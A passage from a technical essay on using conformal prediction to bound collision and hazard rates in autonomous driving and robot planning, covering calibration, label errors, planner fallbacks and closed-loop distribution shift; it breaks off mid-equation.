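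SeqCRC sets the confidence cut-off first, because it determines which boxes need a margin. The later steps reuse the same images, but the cut-off has already been fitted to them, so they are no longer exchangeable with a new image. SeqCRC therefore computes two cut-offs, an optimistic one that assumes the new image will have no loss and a pessimistic one that assumes the maximum loss. A cut-off calibrated with the new image included would lie between them. SeqCRC calibrates the margin and the class sets with the optimistic cut-off, which keeps fewer boxes and so gives larger losses. In operation it uses the pessimistic cut-off, where the extra boxes can only reduce the loss. Both choices are conservative, so a single calibration set is enough.

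This reasoning requires that an extra box never increases the loss. An extra box sometimes does, because the method pairs each object with its nearest box, and a new box can displace one that covered the object better. Andéol and colleagues therefore replace the loss with an upper bound that adding boxes never raises, which makes the sets somewhat larger.

If the location and classification budgets are 0.05 each, the larger of the two losses on each image averages at most 0.1, the sum of the budgets. Both must be large enough to include the confidence budget, which is 0.02 in this experiment, because no margin can recover an object in an image without boxes. The location budget must be at least the confidence budget plus 1/(n+1). Engineers can give a difficult or important task a larger share, but they must fix the split before looking at the calibration data.

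SeqCRC was tested on MS-COCO, a general photo dataset, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The measured losses were below or very close to their targets. At a total budget of 0.1, the detector DETR kept an average of 26 boxes per image under the strict confidence loss. The sizes of the other sets depended heavily on the rule for pairing objects with boxes.

| Pairing rule | Growth of box sides | Classes per box |
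|---|---|---|
| Nearest in position | 1.06 times | 44 |
| Nearest in class | 15 times | 1.04 |
| Mixture of both | 1.4 times | 8.7 |

These are the best results for each rule, and only the mixture is close to usable for both tasks. Doubling the budget to 0.2 reduces the growth of the mixture's sets to 1.04 and their average size to 0.9 classes per box, so some class sets are empty. Both budgets are far from what a safety case needs. In the second railway study, Andéol and colleagues doubted that conformal prediction alone could reach a low enough risk.

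SeqCRC also gives every object in an image the same weight, but an engineer could use MDR to change that. The loss could be 1 if the detector misses an object that lies in the car's path and has an MDR of at least 4 m/s², and 0 otherwise. Keeping more boxes can only shorten a miss, so this loss would not rise, apart from the pairing problem already described. The same method does not work for FSR because FSR grows as the detector keeps more boxes, which is also why SeqCRC gives no guarantee about phantoms. The engineer has to measure unnecessary braking separately and decide whether it is acceptable.

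### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Every conformal guarantee is about agreement with the labels. If annotators overlook some objects, the guarantee is too optimistic. Let η be the share of pedestrians without a label, and suppose the worst case, in which the detector misses all of them too. Calibration never counts these misses, so the true miss rate can be as high as

η + (1 − η)α.

With η = 1%, a calibrated α of 1% allows a true miss rate of up to 2%, and an α of 0.1% allows up to 1.1%. Only better labels can bring the bound below 1%. The worst case is plausible because a pedestrian who is half hidden or in deep shadow is hard for both people and detectors to see.

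Labels for objects that are not there, or boxes in the wrong place, have the opposite effect. Such errors can make labels that are good enough for 95% coverage useless for 99%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration labels are so wrong that no sensible prediction fits them. They will have the 20 largest scores. At α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, and the wrong labels do little harm. At α = 1%, it is the 991st, which belongs to one of the wrong labels, so an annotation error sets the margin for every prediction.

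Andéol and colleagues found inconsistencies of both kinds in MS-COCO. Where several objects of one type appear together, annotators often boxed some individually, left out others and drew another box around the whole group. In a test image of two zebras, the detector placed a good box on each animal and a third around both, which the researchers attribute to such labels in the training data. They warn that the margins can become arbitrarily large if the labels are inconsistent and the model does not repeat the inconsistencies.

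Sometimes several labels are defensible. If a pedestrian stands behind a parked car, one annotator may draw a box around the visible head and shoulders and another around the whole body. An engineer can ask several people to label each case and use the worst of the resulting scores. The prediction set then contains all of their answers with probability at least 1 − α, but it is larger.

### Labels that leave out the hazard

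An accurate label can still omit the quantity that determines whether a crash happens. In the left-turn example, the hazard depends on the distance and speed of the oncoming car, but a box drawn on an image contains neither. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a box 57 pixels tall fits both a 1.7-metre adult at 30 metres and a 1.2-metre child at 21 metres. Covering the true box 99% of the time therefore doesn't bound the error in distance. The remedy is to label the quantities the planner uses, for example by measuring distance with a separate instrument, and to compute the nonconformity score from those quantities.

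A more radical remedy is to label each case by what happened to the system. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) does this for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error, in degrees. The controller multiplies the estimated offset by 0.74 and the estimated heading error by 0.44, then steers according to their sum. Large errors in the two estimates can therefore cancel. If the network overestimates the offset by 1 metre and underestimates the heading error by 1.7 degrees, the steering command barely changes.

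An accuracy test would count both of those estimates as errors. Chakraborty and colleagues instead label an image as a failure if an aircraft starting from that position under this controller eventually leaves the runway. They train a failure detector on these labels and use conformal prediction to guarantee the share of failures it catches. They report that it outperforms detectors based on prediction error or uncertainty. The labels are specific to this controller, so changing the steering rule requires relabeling the images.

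When nobody can write down what counts as unsafe, people can supply the labels. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show a person recordings of a robot and ask them to stop each run when it becomes unsafe. The warning system then raises an alarm whenever the robot comes close to a state at which the person stopped an earlier run. Conformal prediction sets the distance that triggers the alarm, so that the system misses at most a chosen share of unsafe runs. The method reuses the stopped runs for calibration, which helps when there are only about 25 of them. The guarantee refers to what this person would have stopped, so a nervous observer produces earlier warnings than a relaxed one at the same nominal miss rate.

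### Why α times exposure is not a bound

Suppose the score and the labels are right, and a detector has 99% coverage over all encounters with pedestrians, one in 100 of which takes place at an unlit crossing. Misses at unlit crossings can then occur in as many as one in 100 encounters, because marginal coverage allows all the misses to fall there. Multiplying 1% by 1% gives a rate of one in 10,000, which is correct only if the detector misses pedestrians as often at unlit crossings as it does overall.

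ISCaP's factor for errors is the miss rate within the scenario. Marginal coverage implies only

P(miss and scenario) ≤ min(α, P(scenario)),

P(miss | scenario) ≤ α / P(scenario).

An engineer who has only marginal coverage can therefore use α as the bound, without reducing it for exposure. In the example, the second line gives 1%/1%, or 100%, so it provides no useful bound.

Lowering α until the second line becomes useful takes a lot of calibration data. A miss rate of 1% at unlit crossings would require an overall α of 0.01%, which needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. Calibrating on unlit crossings alone needs 99. The difference is smaller than it looks, because 9,999 random encounters include about 100 at unlit crossings. The other 9,900 add almost nothing to what the engineer knows about the dangerous scenario.

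This kind of dilution is easy to overlook in image datasets. SeqCRC assigns a loss of zero to images without objects. If 80% of the calibration images show an empty road, an average loss of 5% over all images allows an average loss of 25% on the images with objects.

### A separate threshold for each kind of case

Class-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, fixes this by dividing the cases into categories and computing each category's threshold from its own cases. Coverage then holds within every category, so multiplying by exposure is valid. If the car can't identify which category applies, for instance because it can't reliably recognise fog, it can use the largest threshold, which is valid for every category.

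Setting a separate threshold for each category requires more data. Dividing encounters by day or night, dry or wet, and town or country makes eight categories. At α = 1%, these need at least 792 cases in total for finite thresholds, or 2,392 for 95% confidence in each category. The engineer also has to define the categories before seeing the scores. Coverage within each category is still only an average.

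### Warning systems calibrated on dangerous cases

Dangerous cases matter most, and they are scarce. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate warning systems on these cases alone. Their driver warning system predicts where other road users will go and computes a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car. A case is dangerous if the true future score falls below a limit. The system cannot observe that score in advance, so it has to warn based on the predicted score.

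For a 5% miss rate, an engineer can record the predicted scores of 19 dangerous cases and set the system to warn whenever a new prediction is no higher than the largest of them. By the same ranking argument as for prediction sets, a new dangerous case exchangeable with the 19 has at most a 1/20 chance of scoring above them all and getting no warning. The paper's formal bound is looser and requires more than 19 cases, and Luo and colleagues advise using about 30 to keep false alarms down.

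With fewer than 19 dangerous cases, a system can achieve a 5% miss rate only by raising more false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based on the ranking of m dangerous cases has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (m + 1)α, where α is the target miss rate. With nine cases and α = 5%, the system must raise an alarm in at least half of safe situations.

They contrast their method with standard statistical learning, whose usual inequality would require about 600 dangerous cases for 95% confidence in a 5% miss rate. That comparison overstates the conformal method's advantage, because the exact calculation given earlier shows that 59 independent cases from one distribution are enough for 95% confidence in the threshold actually used. A manufacturer that ships a single threshold to a whole fleet should want that confidence, and therefore the 59 cases.

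The experiments confirm that the guarantee holds and show that its usefulness depends on the safety score. On nuScenes, with 50 to 70 dangerous cases for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the bound and false alarms occurred in well below 1% of safe cases. A warning system for a robot arm that picks up objects gave false alarms for 11% of successful grasps at a miss rate of 5%, and for 4% at a miss rate of 10%. With random numbers in place of its safety score, the miss rate still stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

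Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that failures cluster, since their guarantee allows many warnings to fail at once. Across 100 random splits of a second driving dataset, from Lyft, the variance of the miss rate was below 0.003, which they consider low. At a target miss rate of 2%, however, the variance was 0.00096, which is a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points and larger than the target. With about 50 dangerous cases in a test set, chance alone produces a spread of about this size. They also took one trajectory from each scene and shuffled the scenes, which removes most of the clustering that a foggy day would cause in a fleet. The result is therefore weak evidence that failures are independent.

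The threshold depends only on dangerous cases, so the guarantee holds however common they are, and an engineer can seek out near-collisions and ignore ordinary driving. As with the flight-test monitor, calculating a rate per encounter requires a separate estimate of how often encounters become dangerous. "Dangerous" here means that another vehicle came too close, and most such cases do not end in a crash. If 5% of them do, the system could miss every crash and still meet its target, so the definition of danger should be as close to the actual harm as the supply of cases allows.

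The mix of dangerous cases in the calibration data matters too. Suppose 90% of them are cars cutting in and 10% are pedestrians stepping out, because cut-ins are easier to stage on a test track. A system that misses half of the pedestrians and none of the cars has a miss rate of 5% on this data. If the two kinds are equally common on the road, it misses 25% of the dangerous cases there. Calibrating each kind separately, with at least 19 cases of each, keeps the miss rate at or below 5% whatever the mix, provided the system can identify the kind of case or always uses the more cautious threshold.

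## Make the planner safe for every value in the prediction set

Calibration limits how often the prediction set leaves out the truth, but this lowers the hazard rate only if the planner uses the set. If the set contains the truth, and the chosen action is safe for every member of the set, then the action is safe for the truth and no hazard occurs. A hazard therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, so

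P(hazard) ≤ α + P(the chosen action is unsafe for some member of the set).

The bound holds even if the two failures are dependent. "The truth" has to include everything that could make the action unsafe, such as the positions of all nearby road users until the manoeuvre ends, and α has to be the probability that the prediction set misses any part of it. With marginal coverage, the bound applies to the average over encounters.

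Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show how much depends on the second condition. They calculate the worst expected loss of an action when the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α:

worst expected loss = L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in),

where L_in is the action's largest loss over the members of the set and L_out its largest loss over all other values. Let the loss be 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise. If the action is safe for every member, L_in is 0 and the worst expected loss is at most α. If the action is unsafe for even one member, L_in is 1 and so is the worst expected loss. Coverage alone then guarantees nothing, because the truth could be that one member every time.

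*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the action with the best worst case over the prediction set is optimal for an agent that wants the highest utility it can secure with probability 1 − α. According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026), any set with the required coverage gives a guarantee of this kind. But the rule always returns an action, even if every available action's worst case is a crash. A safe planner must also check that the worst case is acceptable and have a fallback if it is not.

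### Keeping clear of everyone's possible positions

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland et al., 2023) applies the implication to a robot moving among pedestrians. The planner is a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be, and conformal prediction puts a circle around each predicted position.

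Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian and the circle has a radius of 0.3 metres. The planner then keeps the robot at least 0.8 metres from the predicted position. If the pedestrian is anywhere inside the circle, the real distance is at least 0.5 metres. The researchers split α over the time steps so that, with probability at least 1 − α, the robot stays at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian throughout the mission.

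The proof assumes that the engineer knows how the robot responds to commands and that the robot's movements do not influence the pedestrians. It also assumes that the planner finds a plan satisfying all the constraints at every step.

At α = 5%, the circles contained all the pedestrians' positions in 498 of 500 simulated test trajectories. Replanning at each step instead of following the initial plan reduced the average value of the cost function, which penalised high speeds, from 414 to 367.1. In 100 runs in the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians violated the safety distance once, compared with the five violations allowed under the guarantee. The 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 4.7%, so the experiment only just confirms the 5% target.

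The CARLA controller also differed from the one in the proof. The researchers' model of the car did not match the simulator's, so they let the planner relax its distance constraints when necessary. They also had too few calibration trajectories to correct α for all 60 planning steps, so they corrected it for only 30. The result supports the design, but the theorem does not strictly cover that result.

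### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Perception contracts apply the same idea to errors about the present. A contract assigns to each true state of the system a set of outputs that the perception module might produce there. The module conforms to the contract if its real outputs always belong to these sets. The contract is correct if the controller keeps the system inside a safe group of states, called an invariant, whichever of these outputs it receives. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) explains that the proof carries over to the real system because the sets allow the real system's behaviour. Larger sets make it easier for the module to conform, but *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) warns that they may be useless for proving safety.

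A moving car's true state is unknown, so Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract in reverse to compute all the states that could have produced the module's output. They then control the car as if it were in the riskiest of these states. They prove that the car stays inside the invariant if the module conforms to the contract, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

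The last condition is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, because braking hard enough for the shortest possible distance is also enough for a longer one. It is harder to meet for steering. If the set includes positions on both sides of the lane centre, steering that corrects one makes the other worse.

Miao and colleagues tested cruise control in 54 CARLA scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the learned modules. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the computed set did not contain the true state.

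The set contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data. The sets came from a Bayesian neural network, which outputs a range of answers but doesn't guarantee coverage. Nothing therefore bounds how often the theorem's main condition fails. Conformal calibration could provide that bound. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned sets intended to contain the true state with high probability, and a quadcopter that used them landed safely where the baseline controller failed.

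### Checking every reachable state in advance

An engineer can also check the second condition before deployment using reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach from given starting states. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combine this analysis with conformal bounds on perception error. They divide the possible states into regions, because errors are larger in some states than in others, and give each region a share of α. They record the largest error in each region for each calibration trajectory, then use these maximums to calculate one error bound per region.

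The analysis then finds every state that the system could reach if its errors stayed within the bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the whole trajectory is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The system does not have to search for a safe action while running. If any reachable state is unsafe, the analysis provides no bound on the hazard rate, although the system may still be safe.

Geng and colleagues assume known dynamics and a fixed, known controller. They also require independent calibration trajectories recorded with that controller running, so a new controller requires new data.

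They set α to 5% and compared their regions with time-varying error bounds. In Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must climb a hill, they reduced the total size of the reachable sets from 5.508 to 4.360. The error bounds held on 95.2% of test trajectories. The analysis took 256 hours, compared with 48 hours for the time-based method. For a one-tenth-scale racing car, they verified a distance of 21 centimetres from the walls through a five-second turn, compared with 20 centimetres for the time-based method. The bounds held on 97.5% of test trajectories, and the analysis took 212 hours.

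### Planners that use only part of the set

Having the true value in the prediction set does not ensure safety if the planner acts only on the most likely value. Suppose the set for a pedestrian at the kerb contains "waits" and "crosses", and the planner drives on because waiting is more likely. Coverage may be 99%, but if 10% of pedestrians cross, the car is on a collision course in 10% of encounters. The same problem arises if the planner receives an interval of 27.6 to 32.4 metres for the distance to an obstacle and brakes as if the obstacle were 30 metres away.

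Planners may also discard members that seem implausible or unimportant. The planner in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) ignores obstacles whose collision risk it rates as negligible, and its guarantee covers only the obstacles it keeps. If a prediction set leaves out the truth in 1% of encounters and a later filter removes it in another 2%, the set the planner uses has a miscoverage of 3%.

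The remedy is to calibrate the set that remains after filtering. Every calibration case in which the filter removes the true value gets an infinite nonconformity score. If such cases make up more than about α of the data, no finite threshold reaches the target coverage, and the engineer has to loosen the filter.

Simplified geometry can also remove values from the prediction set. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) simulates a robot that balances on a ball and avoids elliptical obstacles. The planner enlarges each obstacle by lengthening the axes of its ellipse. The enlarged ellipse is easy to compute but slightly smaller than the region the robot should avoid. For obstacles with known motion, the shortfall was at most 4 centimetres. A 10-centimetre margin has to cover this shortfall as well as the robot's deviation from its plan and any movement between planning steps. The shortfall can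 grow with the conformal radius, so the engineer needs to check the margin again for obstacles whose motion is predicted.

### When no action is safe for every member

Prediction sets grow with the time ahead and may eventually leave the planner no room. At α = 10% per time step, Vu and Nguyen's conformal radius is 1.7 centimetres for the present, 18 centimetres after one second and 61 centimetres after 2.5 seconds. The robot also needs 35 centimetres for its body and the safety margin. To plan a path between two round obstacles, it therefore needs a gap of about 0.73 metres now, but 1.92 metres 2.5 seconds ahead. If the predicted gap at that point is 1.5 metres, the planner has to reject the path, even though the robot would probably fit through.

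A planning problem with no solution is called infeasible. The guarantee for the pedestrian planner assumes that the planning problem is always feasible, and so does the closed-loop theorem in *When Environments Shift* (2026), which extends this kind of planning to changed environments. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues describe how to ensure feasibility at every later step as an open problem.

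The usual proof that a problem feasible at the start remains feasible reuses the previous plan, dropping its first step and adding a safe action at the end. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses this argument for linear systems. Around pedestrians, each new prediction changes the constraints, so the planner may have to reject a plan it accepted a moment ago.

Vu and Nguyen let their planner violate the obstacle constraints for a high penalty, which makes the problem formally feasible. An action that violates them is not safe for every value in the prediction set, so a safety argument must count each violation as a failure of the second condition. If the solver finds no answer, the robot continues with its previous plan. The conformal sets eliminated collisions in 30 random crossings but only reduced them in an endless run. With zero collisions in 30 crossings,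 the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is still 9.5% per crossing.

An old plan that ends in a safe state is a sound fallback if it was safe for every value in the earlier prediction sets and those sets contain the true values until the manoeuvre ends. This holds even if the plan is unsafe for some values in the newest set. The fallback therefore needs coverage over the whole manoeuvre, whereas a planner that finds a new plan at every step needs coverage only one step ahead. Calibrating only the one-step sets gives no guarantee for the fallback.

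*OcclusionCBF* (2026) describes a controller that always keeps a backup manoeuvre available. It confines the robot to states from which the backup avoids every predicted motion of hidden obstacles, so the backup always satisfies the constraints. When a new prediction abruptly changes the constraints, the proof requires the robot to be in a state from which the backup still works.

### Stopping as a fallback

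Stopping as a fallback takes time and space. Vu and Nguyen's robot must lean before it can slow down, and its planner limits acceleration to 0.26 m/s². From its top speed of 0.5 m/s, it needs at least 1.9 seconds and about half a metre to stop, while other road users keep moving.

Stopping can also create a hazard. A car that brakes hard may be struck from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. An aeroplane can't stop in the air. Even where standing still is harmless, a robot surrounded by large prediction sets may never move again, which Lindemann and colleagues call the robot freezing problem. Miao and colleagues exclude the trivial solution "always brake and stop" by asking for a correction that interferes as little as possible.

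The hazard analysis must therefore include the fallback. If the planner otherwise acts only when it finds an action safe for every member, the bound becomes

P(hazard) ≤ α + P(no safe plan) × P(harm | no safe plan).

The software can log every time it finds no safe plan, so a test fleet can measure how often this happens without labelled data. Estimating how often the fallback then causes harm is harder and requires realistic traffic, including vehicles behind the car.

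### A larger set can raise the hazard rate

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s when it first detects an obstacle. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², it needs 13 metres to stop. The estimated distance to the obstacle is equally likely to be anything from 13 to 53 metres. The planner subtracts a conformal margin from the estimate and brakes normally if the result is at least 13 metres. Otherwise it makes an emergency stop, and one emergency stop in 50 ends in a collision, usually from behind.

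With a margin of q metres, the planner cannot make a safe normal stop in a fraction q/40 of encounters. The margins in the table are invented. They grow quickly as α falls because a few distance errors are very large.

| Miscoverage α | Margin | Encounters with an emergency stop | Harm from emergency stops | Bound on collisions per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 m | 2.5% | 0.05% | 10.05% |
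| 1% | 2.4 m | 6% | 0.12% | 1.12% |
| 0.1% | 6 m | 15% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| 0.01% | 15 m | 37.5% | 0.75% | 0.76% |

Reducing α from 1% to 0.1% lowers the bound by almost two thirds. Reducing it again to 0.01% nearly doubles the bound, because the car then makes an emergency stop in more than a third of encounters. Coverage is highest at 0.01%, so choosing α by coverage alone would not minimize the bound.

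Changing the car's behaviour can help more than changing α. Slowing to 8 m/s cuts the stopping distance to 8.8 metres. With the six-metre margin, emergency stops then occur in 4.5% of encounters instead of 15%. If the risk of each emergency stop stays the same, the bound falls from 0.40% to 0.19%. A more accurate distance estimate would also help, because it would allow a smaller margin at the same α.

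### Misses that do no harm

The bound counts every miss as a hazard, although many misses are harmless. An obstacle may be beyond the far end of the interval, or slightly closer than the near end but still far enough away for the car to stop in time. The true hazard rate can therefore be well below α.

The engineer can claim some of this credit without extra evidence. If only overestimates of distance are dangerous, the engineer can use the overestimate as the nonconformity score, as in the table, so that underestimates no longer count towards α. If the planner always keeps two metres of clearance beyond the set, the engineer can calculate the miscoverage of a set enlarged by two metres.

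Any further reduction requires an estimate of P(harm | miss), the share of misses that lead to harm, and a low accident count is not enough to provide one. In the CARLA intersection, the car violated the safety distance in one run, when five were permitted, but the one-step sets also left out the true value in only 0.015% of cases, when 0.17% was permitted. The sets were larger than necessary, which could explain the low count even if every miss led to harm. For the cruise-control test, Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to sets that left out the true state, but estimating P(harm | miss) would also require the number of such misses in the 42 safe scenarios.

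If 299 independent encounters with a miss all end without harm, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of misses are harmful. At α = 0.1%, this bounds the hazard rate from misses at 0.001%, or one in 100,000 encounters. But collecting 299 natural misses at that α takes about 299,000 encounters. If none of those encounters ends in harm, the engineer can directly claim, with the same confidence, a hazard rate of at most about one in 100,000, so counting misses separately doesn't reduce the driving needed.

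The saving comes from replaying recorded misses in simulation or injecting artificial ones, as in ISCaP. Injected misses must last as long as real ones and occur in the same conditions, and the simulator must reproduce how the planner and other road users react. For example, if real misses last two seconds in fog, tests with single-frame misses in clear weather cannot show that the real ones are harmless.

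An estimate of P(harm | miss) also applies only to the α at which the engineer measured it. At α = 10%, most misses may be small errors that the car can tolerate. At α = 0.1%, only the largest errors still count as misses, and these are more likely to cause a crash. Lowering α a hundredfold may therefore reduce the hazard rate by much less than a hundredfold.

When several actions are safe for every value in the prediction set, the planner can choose among them to limit the harm if the true value falls outside it. Wang and Dobriban criticise the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case within the set, because that rule ignores what happens outside the set. Passing a parked van at 50 km/h and at 30 km/h may both be safe for every predicted pedestrian position, so both have the same bound α on the probability of a collision. If a pedestrian appears outside the set, the slower car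 has more time to stop and hits less hard if it cannot.

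## Keep coverage valid when the planner changes what the sensors see

A planner that uses prediction sets drives differently from one that doesn't, so its sensors record different views. Suppose an engineer calibrates a detector on camera views recorded while a car passes one metre away from parked vans. The calibrated detector sends enlarged boxes to the planner, which now keeps two metres away or waits behind the van. The camera then records the vans, and the people behind them, from angles that are rare in the calibration data.

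Closed-loop shift is a change in a module's inputs caused by the system's own actions. It breaks exchangeability even if the roads, the weather and the detector stay the same. Suppose that, at the calibrated threshold, the detector misses obstacles in 1% of frontal views and 10% of oblique ones. If 5% of the calibration views are oblique, the miss rate is 1.45%. If the planner's new paths make half of the views oblique, the miss rate rises to 5.5%. Recalibrating on the new views may not restore valid coverage, because the new threshold changes the planner's paths again.

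### One room as one calibration case

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using a score that does not depend on the route. A four-legged robot crosses a room of chairs to reach a goal, and a pretrained detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs. Each calibration case is an entire room instead of a single view.

For each room, the researchers run the detector from every state in a fixed sample. They then find the smallest margin that makes the boxes enclose all the visible chairs in every view:

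U = min { q : A_s ⊆ B_s + q for every sampled state s }.

Here A_s is the space filled by the chairs visible from state s, B_s is the space inside the detected boxes, and B_s + q is those boxes expanded by q metres on every side. A single bad view can determine a room's score. The views within a room depend on each other, but the rooms are independent draws from one distribution, so the usual conformal threshold on the room scores is valid. The score already accounts for the views along any path the planner takes through the sampled states of a new room, so an engineer can change the planner without recalibrating.

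The calibration data were 400 simulated rooms, each eight metres square with one to five chairs, and 2,000 sampled states. The researchers set α to 15% and required 99% confidence that the miss rate would be no higher than that with the one calibration set they used. By the Beta law, this means using the 357th smallest of the 400 scores, which gives an average miss rate of about 11%. The resulting margin was 0.75 metres.

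### From a missed chair to a collision

The robot keeps a map of the free floor. It marks a spot as free as soon as any view shows it outside the enlarged boxes, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot looks around. Without this rule, the enlarged boxes would leave the robot little room to move. But one wrong view can permanently erase part of a chair from the map, so the guarantee has to cover all views at once.

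If a new room's score is at most the threshold, no sampled view puts a visible chair in free space. The planner stays out of areas that the camera has not seen, and it rejects every state from which a collision would be inevitable. A collision therefore requires a room whose score exceeds the threshold:

P(collision) ≤ P(U > threshold) ≤ α.

This applies the earlier argument, that an action safe for the whole prediction set is safe for the truth, to a whole room.

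The bound applies per room, and a room counts as unsafe if the robot can collide from at least one permitted starting state. For a robot that works in one home for years, α = 15% allows a collision on every trip in 15% of homes. If every home has the same number of trips, the bound per trip is also 15%, but the collisions may all happen to the same families.

### Worst-case and averaged calibration compared

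Dixit and colleagues compared their worst-case calibration with one that averages misses over both rooms and states. At the same α, averaging gave a margin of only 0.05 metres. In 100 new simulated rooms, the averaged calibration exceeded the permitted miss rate at every level they tried, while the worst-case calibration stayed within it.

They also changed the planner so that it gave ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal when choosing a route. The table shows the results for both calibrations at α = 15%.

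| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Trials with a missed obstacle | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over states | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged over states | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst case over states | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case over states | 10 | 2% | 0% |

With averaged calibration, the new planner caused more misses but far fewer collisions. The miss rate alone is a poor guide to the hazard rate once the bound has failed, because the route determines which misses lead to collisions.

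The comparison probably overstates the effect of closed-loop shift. Averaged calibration limits the share of views with a miss, but the test counts trials with at least one miss. If 15% of views contain a miss, most trials with dozens of views could contain one even if the planner didn't change what the sensors see. Isolating the shift would require measuring the miss rate per view along the new paths.

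The researchers tried both methods on a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. With averaged calibration, the robot missed an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With worst-case calibration, 27 of the 30 trials were safe. Three failures are compatible with a 15% failure limit but do not confirm it, since the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 24%. The real rooms held four to eight chairs, more than most calibration rooms, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

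### What worst-case scoring assumes and costs

The worst-case margin is 15 times the averaged one. Adding 0.75 metres to each of two facing boxes narrows the gap between them by 1.5 metres. In the tightest hardware arrangements, the robot had about 0.4 metres of usable floor in a passage 1.8 metres wide.

The requirement is strict because one failure among 2,000 views makes the whole room count as a failure. If views failed independently, 85% of rooms would be free of failures only if the detector failed in at most about one view in 12,000. Neighbouring views tend to fail together, so the actual requirement is less strict. A better detector also reduces the margin, but rooms used to train it can't be used for calibration. With 200 rooms for fine-tuning and 200 for calibration, the margin fell to 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of trials. With 300 and 100, the margin rose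 to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%.

Collecting more views of the same rooms does not make up for having too few rooms. With 400 rooms and 99% confidence, the lowest α that gives a finite threshold is about 1.1%. A road vehicle would need thousands of independent, fully labelled scenes to support an α of 0.1%.

The proof takes the maximum over all states, but the calibration checks only 2,000 samples, about 31 per square metre of floor. The real robot takes pictures wherever it is, and a chair leg may disappear from view between two sampled positions. An engineer could test extra positions in held-out rooms and add a margin for the difference.

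The robot must also know its own position, and the obstacles must stand still. Moving obstacles are the harder problem. A new path changes only how a chair looks to the robot, but it may also make a pedestrian stop, hurry or turn back.

### Road users who react to the vehicle

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated agents that predict and avoid each other. They first recorded the agents with none allowing for prediction errors, then calibrated the prediction sets and gave them to the planner. Only one agent used the sets in the two-agent simulations, while all three did in the three-agent simulations.

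| Calibration | Two agents: misses (15% allowed) | Two agents: success | Three agents: misses (10% allowed) | Three agents: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 12.35% | 96.5% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with a retrained predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

One-time calibration was far too cautious with two agents, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer therefore can't assume that closed-loop shift makes a calibrated system safer. Most misses were harmless, though, and one-time calibration with three agents led to collisions in only 2.33% of trials.

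The repair is to recalibrate on data from the current planner, update the planner with the new threshold, and repeat until the threshold stops changing. Each round used 250 new trajectories, and a smoothing rule limited how much the threshold could change. Once the threshold stops changing, the planner that uses it produces data with the same distribution as the data used to calibrate it, so coverage holds again. Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if a change in one round's threshold causes a smaller change in the next round's.

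There is no guarantee before that point, and the process may not stay there. In the three-agent test without retraining, the sets started to change again when the researchers ran more rounds. The miss rates in the table are also a more lenient measure than the one in the guarantee, because they give the share of individual predictions that fell outside the sets, whereas the guarantee limits the share of whole trajectories with any such miss at a given prediction distance.

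### A margin for each policy change

A manufacturer needs coverage during the updates too, since the vehicles are already on the road. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for the way other agents may react to the next policy. They assume that a change in the vehicle's commands can move the other agents by at most a known multiple of that change. If q is the threshold from the latest data and r_old the radius in use, the new radius must satisfy

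r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|,

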